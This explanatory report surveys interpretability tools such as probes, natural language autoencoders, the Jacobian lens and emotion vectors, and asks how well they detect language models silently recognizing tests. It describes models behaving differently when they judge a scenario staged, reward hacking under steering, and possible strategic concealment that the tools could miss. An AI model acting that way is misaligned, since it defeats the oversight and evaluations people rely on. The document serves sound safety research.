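# Combining an outside interpretability tool with an AI developer's own

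## Two tools, one model, and no answer key

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. AI developers use it to examine their models before release with tools they built themselves, and outside researchers are beginning to apply their own tools to the same models. Both groups want to know whether a model recognized a prompt as a test without saying so. If it did, its good behavior in that test is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

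Researchers call this unverbalized evaluation awareness, and the model's output cannot show whether it is present. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second language model search the first model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain why a low count is hard to interpret. They cite measurements by the UK government's AI Security Institute on two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. The newer model may be better at noticing tests and less inclined to mention them, though a count of spontaneous remarks alone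 would suggest that it notices them less often.

Asking the model afterwards does not supply the answer either, because the question changes the input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a model asked such a question can combine cues it had not combined while writing its response. The method also depends on the model answering honestly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) applies this method systematically, appending yes-or-no questions to a finished transcript and averaging the verdicts into a score. That score measures how recognizable the transcript is to a model told to look for signs of a test, not what happened during the original response.

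The remaining candidate is the dataset's label, which records where a prompt came from. A benchmark question can pass for ordinary homework, and a real user may be testing the model with a trick prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their tool on 50 transcripts of everyday coding work at Anthropic, it flagged two as showing awareness of evaluation, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. By the label these are two errors. Whether they are errors about the model's internal state, nobody can say. What is missing is a reference standard, meaning a measurement that can serve as the correct answer when one scores another measurement. (Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training a model to print a special marker whenever it recognizes a test.)

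### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one list of numbers for each token. That list is an activation, and it is the raw material of every tool discussed here. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

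activation after this layer = activation after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information forward between token positions, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect everything before it. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, then transforms attention's output at each position separately. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers produces 80,000 activations, and researchers usually read only a few of them. Two tools can therefore give different results just because their users applied them to different activations.

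A readout is any procedure that turns an activation into a statement or a score about what the model represents. The simplest is the linear probe, a direction in the space of possible activations. It gives one number for each activation, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for evaluation awareness by subtracting the average activation in deployment contexts (ordinary use) from the average activation in testing contexts. They did this for six datasets at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 probes, and kept the best one from each dataset.

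A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, can be used without first choosing a property to look for. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The output is a short list of active features and their strengths. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to infer what each one stands for from the texts that activate it most.

Lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, ranks words by how strongly the activation tends to make the model output them, now or later. Both work token by token, so, as Barez and colleagues note, a reading of "photo" may be part of "photoperiodism" or of some other word.

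A verbalizer turns an activation into a passage of English. The main example below is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one model describes the activation and another rebuilds it from the description. The descriptions can contain invented details. An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as whether the model believes it is in an evaluation, and returns an answer. This is convenient, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

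These readouts show, at most, that an activation contains some information, which the model may never use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers try steering. They add a direction, multiplied by some strength, to an activation while the model is running and check whether its behavior changes. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The team then took the NLA's descriptions, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned the difference into a direction. Adding it at a single token made odd answers more common, and did so more effectively than adding a random direction. Such a result is evidence that the direction influences behavior, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction means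 because, as Barez and colleagues warn, one intervention may act on several features at once.

### Scoring a readout

A readout's true-positive rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Both depend heavily on which cases are counted. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) fitted a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), to separate standard benchmark questions from casual requests by chat users. She then tried it on opening lines from a conversational test set and on chat requests that she had rewritten into benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The table shows her percentages as counts per 1,000 prompts of each kind.

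| Kind of prompt | Flagged as a test | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 988 | 12 |
| Test, casual format | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 945 | 55 |

On the two kinds of prompt the probe learned from, benchmark-format tests and casual ordinary use, its true-positive rate is 98.8% and its false-positive rate is zero. Over all four rows, the true-positive rate is 49% (988 out of 2,000) and the false-positive rate is 47% (945 out of 2,000). Flagging prompts at random would do about as well, because the probe had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark.

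Most readouts return a score, so the two rates depend on where the user sets the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. Suppose three tests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary requests score 0.6 and 0.2. The test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Using the flags in the table as scores gives an AUC of 0.99 on the two familiar kinds of prompt and 0.51 on all four.

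*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model it covers, which means the evaluation prompt scored higher than the deployment prompt in more than seven out of ten pairs. A comparison with random probes suggests that this separation is more than a generic property of the activations. But the labels again came from the datasets, so the AUC measures how well the probes identify the source of a prompt. It remains unknown how often they detect the model recognizing an evaluation.

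The AUC also doesn't reflect how rare the real cases are, which anyone acting on a flag has to consider. If the model recognized ten of 1,000 transcripts as tests, a tool with a 90% true-positive rate and a 4% false-positive rate would correctly flag nine of those ten and wrongly flag about 40 others.

### The same reading and the right reading

In measurement theory, which developed in psychology and the other social sciences, an instrument is reliable if repeated measurements give the same reading, and valid if the reading reflects the property it is supposed to reflect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both ideas to language models that grade other models' work, and they also apply directly to readouts of activations.

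An instrument can be consistent without being accurate. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), a study from outside interpretability, used eye-test charts on which every symbol points the same way. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, gave one direction for the whole chart in 96% of trials, but its accuracy was only 43.0%, so a check for consistency alone would have passed it. Devbunova's probe has the same weakness. It flagged between 94.3% and 94.6% of reformatted chat requests at each of the five layers for which she gives full results, but it was detecting the wrong property.

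The tools may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that agreement between retrained versions of a tool is a separate requirement that standard checks of predictive accuracy do not capture.

Validity is harder to check, because a failing tool seldom produces an obvious error. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents six failures in which the measurement returned a plausible number, and recommends trying each tool first on cases with a known answer. Sometimes the data fit two meanings equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training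 texts contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to these people could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and more texts like these would not show which.

To break the link between format and label, Devbunova fitted a new probe on all four kinds of prompt. On held-out examples, it flagged only 7.2% of the reformatted chat requests and 100% of the casual tests. This is an improvement, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears. A casual opening line contains little that would mark it as a test, so the probe may have reached 100% only by learning to tell one collection of conversations from another.

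### What makes a tool external, and what makes it independent

An internal instrument is a readout that the developer of the model being examined built and runs. An external instrument is one that people outside that developer designed and control, meaning that they decide what to measure, which prompts to use, what threshold to set, and what to report. The computation may still run on the developer's machines. It may have to if the model is closed, because outsiders cannot download the weights, which is why arrangements such as the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 matter. The terms depend on the model being examined, so an NLA is an internal instrument on Claude but an external one on the open models from other developers for which Anthropic has released trained NLAs.

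As of late 2026, no published study appears to compare an outside tool with a developer's unreleased tool on the same closed model. Evidence about such pairs of tools has to come from open-weight models, models with planted states, and the theory of diagnostic tests.

An outside tool can still make the same mistakes as the developer's own. Two tools have dependent errors when they tend to go wrong on the same cases. How likely this is depends on who built each tool, who runs it, what data its makers fitted it on, and what principle it works by. Two tools can differ in one of these ways and be the same in the others.

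Separate builders can arrive at the same design. While Anthropic was developing the NLA, a researcher named Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. Both use one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild it from the description. The two versions would be unlikely to share a programming mistake, but they could well share a weakness of the method itself, such as a tendency to invent details that do little harm to the reconstruction.

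Running a tool is different from building it. A university group that downloads one of Anthropic's released NLAs can choose its own prompts and publish results the company might have preferred to leave out, but Anthropic still chose the tool's training data and design.

Shared data is easier to overlook. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a probe for unverbalized awareness in the open-weight model QwQ-32B. Its 400 prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Nguyen and colleagues had also used, and are constructed following their approach. Half of the prompts in each class list "testing" as option A and half as option B, so that the probe cannot rely on the answer letter alone. But any quirk of the prompts that nobody balanced can affect both probes. An outside team and a developer could each build and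 run a probe this way, independently of each other, and still make the same errors. The choice of data matters even when builder and principle stay the same. Lee and colleagues describe researchers who found a feature for refusing requests by training an SAE on chat-formatted text, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

A single company can have two tools that work on different principles. At Anthropic, which had both tools, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their NLA's descriptions with SAE features and generally found strong agreement. For evaluation awareness, comparing an NLA with a probe is more useful because they can go wrong in different ways. The usual kind of probe needs examples labeled as tests or ordinary use, and it can pick up other differences between the two sets, as Devbunova's did. An NLA learns by reconstructing activations without those labels,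 so it avoids this source of error. However, it tends to invent details, which a probe can't do because it returns a single number.

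## What the developers' own tools measure

Anthropic has published the designs of three of its internal tools: the NLA, the J-lens and a set of emotion vectors. Researchers use all three to make claims about what Claude is thinking, but each one computes something narrower. An emotion vector, for instance, is a direction derived from stories about one emotion. Two tools that measure different things can disagree even when both work correctly, so anyone comparing an outside tool with one of these first needs to know what the developer's tool measures.

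### How an NLA learns to write descriptions

Both language models in an NLA start as copies of the model being examined. The verbalizer, a full copy, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which replaces the token at one marked position in the prompt. It then writes four or five short snippets of English. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a learned matrix and offset convert its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

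Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The average runs over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the loss compares their directions but not their sizes.

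This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the team started from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. They therefore added a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

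The verbalizer is first trained on summaries that Claude wrote without seeing the activations. The team prompted Claude to work out what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and acknowledges that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The summaries are therefore Claude's guesses about a text, and their style persists through the rest of the training.

Reinforcement learning follows the warm start. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor converts each into an estimate of that activation, and descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn more reward. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start. Readability depends heavily on the warm start and the penalty. In some early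 runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

The team reports reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An NLA typically scores between 0.3 and 0.4 after the warm start, and the fully trained NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what always returning the average would produce.

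The score doesn't show what that 30% contains. If recognizing a test accounted for 1% of the variance in a model's activations, a verbalizer that never mentioned it would lose about 0.01 of FVE, though a safety researcher might consider that omission the most important one the tool could make.

The compute required also limits what an NLA can cover. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each NLA also reads only one layer, which in the team's main evaluations was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

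To measure evaluation awareness, the team therefore picks 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, generates a description for each, and has another language model check whether the description refers to a test. The checker agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. The team marks a whole transcript as aware if the checker flags even one description. They call this rule arbitrary, and it magnifies small error rates. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and such mistakes occurred independently, about 5% of transcripts would be marked, which is close to the rate of two in 50 on everyday coding work.

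### False details and true themes

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme held up more often than claims about named people, sources or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage did not cite. Most of the false claims were, like this one, related to the topic.

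The team also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. A claim in the final description was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier positions, so they give more weight to claims that recur across adjacent tokens. This is a sensible filter, but ten matching descriptions are weaker evidence than ten independent observations. Neighboring activations carry much of the same context and the same verbalizer produces all the descriptions, so a mistaken inference can also recur.

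More training does not seem to solve the problem. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while the quality of the writing declined. All of these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, so they can't verify a description's claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The team recommends reading descriptions for their themes and testing the resulting hypotheses by other methods.

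### Identifying an activation without describing it

Reconstruction requires a description specific enough for the second model to recover the right activation. A description can do this without accurately describing what the activation contains, just as a license plate number identifies a car without describing its engine.

Chalnev ran into this problem earlier in 2026. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report, describes his counterpart to the NLA, built for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. He generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, converted each description back into an activation, and checked which of the 1,000 originals was nearest. The descriptions did well on this test, with the correct original nearest 95.7% of the time and among the five nearest 99.1% of the time.

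He then tested whether the same kind of description could be used to answer simple questions about a text. A linear probe classified the activation at the text's last token directly, while GPT-5 classified it from the description.

| What had to be determined | Accuracy of the linear probe | Accuracy from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
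| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions came close on the topic of a news story and the tense of a sentence. They were about as accurate as a coin toss on the language of the text, and reached only 78.5% after Chalnev added multilingual text to the training. The descriptions also left out arithmetic information that was present in the activation. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe recovered the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the description contained that digit in 52% of cases and never contained the full answer.

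Some of this gap comes from the design of the comparison, because each probe had labeled examples of the one question it had to answer and the verbalizer had none. Chalnev's tool also differs from Anthropic's. Its descriptions were at most 128 tokens long, and according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), its warm start trained it to answer questions and predict the surrounding tokens, while Anthropic's used written summaries. Chalnev suspects that a verbalizer that starts by guessing the original text will keep doing so, because the reconstruction objective rewards it. His percentages therefore can't be used as estimates of the NLAs' accuracy on Claude, though both tools share the training objective that worries him.

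*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) tested one of the NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The test used the reconstructor to convert each of several candidate descriptions into an activation, then selected the description whose activation was closest to the real one. When the other candidates described activations from other conversations, this method selected the correct description in all 320 comparisons. A separate language model then changed a single claim in the correct description, for instance from trademark law to copyright law, and left nearly all of the wording alone. When the alternatives were these altered descriptions, the method selected the original only 60.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

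This second result rests on 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from chance to a little above 70%. The scoring may also pull the result toward 50%, because Denamganaï treats the NLA's own description as the true one. Such descriptions often contain false details, so some claims may already have been false before they were altered. Even so, the contrast between the two tests is large. A private code between the two models can't explain it, because rewording a description without changing its meaning did very little damage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

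*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a philosophical paper from the same month, explains why the objective permits this. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. The second could be true, false or missing, and the score would change only as far as the extra words happened to change the reconstructor's estimate of the activation. Reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to recover the activation, but not whether it is faithful, which for Šekrst and Geld means that the activation actually plays the role the text assigns to it.

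They compare this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found internal features for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for another state, the answer changed accordingly, for example to "Sacramento" for California. The swap should have failed if the original features had not represented the state, so the experiment could have shown that description to be wrong in a way that a reconstruction score cannot.

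Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that the score measures how similar the reconstructed activation is to the original. But Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic also announced the tool as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text, and that news coverage repeated the phrase without the technical paper's reservations.

### The evidence that the descriptions are informative

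Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their results in May 2026, months before these two critiques, and some of their experiments are directly relevant to the objection. They chose five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should encode, such as user traits implied by the conversation. In all three Claude models, the descriptions conveyed more of this information as training went on. Some gains were small. On one classification task, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86%.

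They also deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that the reconstructor relies more on the true ones. But the trend was noisy, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld read this as evidence for their view that the score rewards closeness to the right region of activation space. On that view, true claims usually do best because they are usually closest, and false claims on the right topic earn partial credit.

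The steering experiments are stronger evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 is asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it tends to end the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and steered with the difference at that one token, as in the experiment with rewards. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

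The rabbit experiment alone could mean that the added direction just makes words like "mouse" more likely. That wouldn't explain why the edit from "reward" to "penalty" made Claude give odd numbers more often, since the edit mentioned no numbers that the model could copy. However, small details of the prompt change the model's behavior in that experiment, and the team reports that the setup did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

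Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits find directions that really influence the output. But they argue that it remains unclear whether the direction is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward one kind of answer, since all of these would respond to the same intervention. This seems right. Changing the model's behavior may not require knowing which of them it is, but reporting what the model believed does require it.

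For evaluation awareness, the NLA's measurements rose and fell as expected when the team compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, or steered the model toward or away from awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation encoding artificial phrasing or benchmark layout would produce the same pattern, and Devbunova's probe did pick up such features instead of awareness. The steering result is the hardest to explain by layout alone, because the steering direction came from two matched prompts, one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. But the direction could still represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the current conversation. The two flagged conversations about designing evaluations also suggest this.

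Other researchers have since found that NLA descriptions can contain more than the model reports from the text itself. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests an NLA for Qwen3-8B on attributes of a text's writer, including the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model had to name the attribute from either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. A verbalizer that only repeated fragments of the text would be unlikely to achieve this. The result is good evidence that NLAs can bring out information the model doesn't readily report. However, the test covered facts about the writer, which researchers can check, and not the model's view of its own situation.

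### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which defines it by a formula that anyone with access to the model's weights can compute. The J-lens has no verbalizer, so it can't produce a made-up explanation.

The formula starts from a small change. Suppose someone nudges the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how strongly each number in the final activation responds to each number in the earlier one. The J-lens averages these matrices:

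J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The effect appears at position t′, which is either t or later. The team averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's original training text. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix an activation's general effect with how the model uses it in that context, and averaging is meant to leave only the general effect.

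To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The function norm rescales the result, the unembedding matrix W converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the ranked list of words. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted, but the lists included "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

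Each vocabulary token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the activation has dimensions, so combining enough of them could represent almost any activation, in many different ways. The team therefore combines only a few vectors at a time and allows no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all points these combinations can reach. The limit on the number of vectors is somewhat arbitrary, as the team acknowledges, so the J-space has no sharp boundary.

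The J-lens measures an average tendency to cause words. Anthropic's researchers go further and argue that the J-space works like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use at once. Their evidence includes interventions in which they suppressed the J-space and the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings, and removing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behavior that the model had not otherwise shown. These results support the claim that the directions influence behavior in tests, but a single reading is weaker evidence. If "fake" ranks high, the model may have judged the scenario to be staged, or it may be processing a story about forged paintings.

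The tool's design also limits what it can detect. Its basic form covers only concepts that a single token can express, although the team describes extensions to longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next word.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation for the noise. Their analysis, from August 2026, asks when an average of local effects is a good summary of what the rest of the network does. Let f be the function that takes an activation and returns the average final-layer activation at the current and later positions. This function is not linear, but it has a best linear approximation, the one with the smallest average squared error. Its matrix is

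B = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. Yan and colleagues show that J(ℓ) equals B exactly if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Otherwise the two differ, by an amount that depends on how the distribution departs from a Gaussian and how that departure varies together with f.

The average slope of a function can differ from the slope of its best-fitting straight line. For example, let h be a single number with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and let f(h) = h². The slope of f at any point is 2h, so the average slope is 2. If h follows a bell curve, the best-fitting line also has a slope of 2. If h follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4, twice the average slope.

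A second error arises because even the best linear approximation misses the nonlinear part of f. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink toward the output, where fewer layers remain between the activation and the result. This matches the poor readings in early layers. Their theorem shows when the J-lens is close to the best linear forecast of the model's later activations, but it doesn't establish whether that forecast amounts to a thought.

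They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average effect. In many of these pairs, a token affects the output at its own position or close by. The rest involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. When they kept only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, the lens became better at finding the correct intermediate concepts. The definition covers words the model might output "now or later", but much of what a reader sees, especially in later layers, relates to what the model might output now.

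### Emotion vectors

With emotion vectors, the researchers choose the vocabulary in advance. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (Peiris, 2026) summarizes and criticizes the method of Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who began with 171 human emotion concepts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories portraying each emotion, then used the stories to derive a direction for it in the model's activation space. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so that the direction would not simply detect that word. Each emotion vector is in effect a linear probe labeled with an emotion from the list.

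The score measures how closely an activation resembles those associated with stories about an emotion such as desperation. Peiris describes the vectors as local, meaning they track the emotion relevant at that point in the text rather than a lasting mood. The same direction can respond to a fictional character, a user or Claude itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and that the directions for the current speaker overlap with those from third-person stories. A high desperation score alone therefore doesn't establish whose desperation it is.

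Most of the evidence that the vectors matter comes from steering. Adding or subtracting them changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. Steering toward desperation made it more likely to engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored, although nothing in its writing sounded desperate. Steering away from calm also increased reward hacking, but the output was visibly agitated, with capitalized outbursts and open statements that the model was going to cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything.

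There are two objections to inferring an emotion from the score. The first is that the stories may give the emotion away through ordinary vocabulary. The example story for "desperate" is about a man facing arrest who has lost his job and been left by his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that often occur near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the procedure with static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers whatever the context, and averages them over a story. These averages were enough to identify the emotions, even in stories on new topics and despite the ban on naming the emotion. The static vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of the result, with AUCs only 0.04 to 0.13 below those of directions taken from the stories.

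This shows that successful classification is weak evidence for a concept of emotion inside the model. It doesn't bear on the steering results, since a list of word vectors has no behavior to steer. Anthropic had not released the original stories, so the replication tests the procedure and not Claude's activations on those stories.

Peiris raises the other objection, which does apply to steering. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction fitted to stories about desperation will also pick up the situations in which people become desperate, such as running out of options. If the model's representation of such a situation drives the reward hacking, adding the desperation vector would increase the hacking even if the model didn't represent desperation as an emotion. Peiris points to the steering experiment in which the model cheated more while its writing stayed composed.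 This fits her reading well, but an emotion could also affect the model's decisions without affecting its style.

The choice of 171 human emotions also determines what the vectors can miss. A property of the model's state that lies at right angles to every vector doesn't change any of the scores. Peiris suggests strategic concealment as a possible case, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, describes episodes that could be used to test her hypothesis. Until someone tests it, unchanged scores on every emotion vector are poor evidence that nothing alarming is happening inside the model.

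## How an outside tool reaches a closed model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. Such tests use the model's answers. An interpretability tool needs the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't receive. An outside researcher who wants to use such a tool therefore needs the developer's cooperation, a different model, or readings the developer has already published.

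| Route | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a tool inside the developer | What the tool shows about the closed model, on the cases the terms allow | That the developer supplied the right model and a fair set of cases |
| Send a protocol for the developer to run | What a fixed procedure gives on the closed model | The same, and that the developer followed the procedure and returned every result |
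| Run the developer's released tool on an open-weight model | Whether the method works as described, down to single activations | That the closed model is similar in the ways that matter |
| Reanalyze published readings | Whether the readings support the developer's conclusions | That the readings are accurate and the developer didn't select them |

A probe fitted to one model won't work on another, because each model develops its own internal representations during training. An outside team therefore usually brings a method for building the tool and fits it again on the closed model. For a linear probe, a few hundred labeled prompts may be enough. An NLA takes far more compute to train, so permission to use one is of little use without computing time.

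### Working inside the developer

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations whose staff will work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

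Three of the four will mainly study behavior and records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their plan to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control, and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

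Goodfire, which builds and sells interpretability software, will use its own platform to analyze what happens inside OpenAI's models. Its researchers will have access to internal signals from training, according to a summary of Goodfire's announcement by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. They will look for known risks and for unexpected behavior that conventional monitoring might miss, work that Goodfire calls model forensics. OpenAI says the main objective is monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, in a description reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the collaboration progresses, though none appear to have come out by early December 2026.

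This is the closest public example of an outside interpretability tool at work on a closed model. Whether the tool is fully external depends on how much of the work Goodfire controls. Goodfire designed the platform, but a team that debugs training runs for OpenAI's researchers will probably spend much of its time on those researchers' questions. The stated aims do not include comparing Goodfire's readings with those of OpenAI's own tools. The debugging could also complicate such a comparison. If OpenAI changes a training run in response to Goodfire's findings, later readings will come from a model that those findings helped shape.

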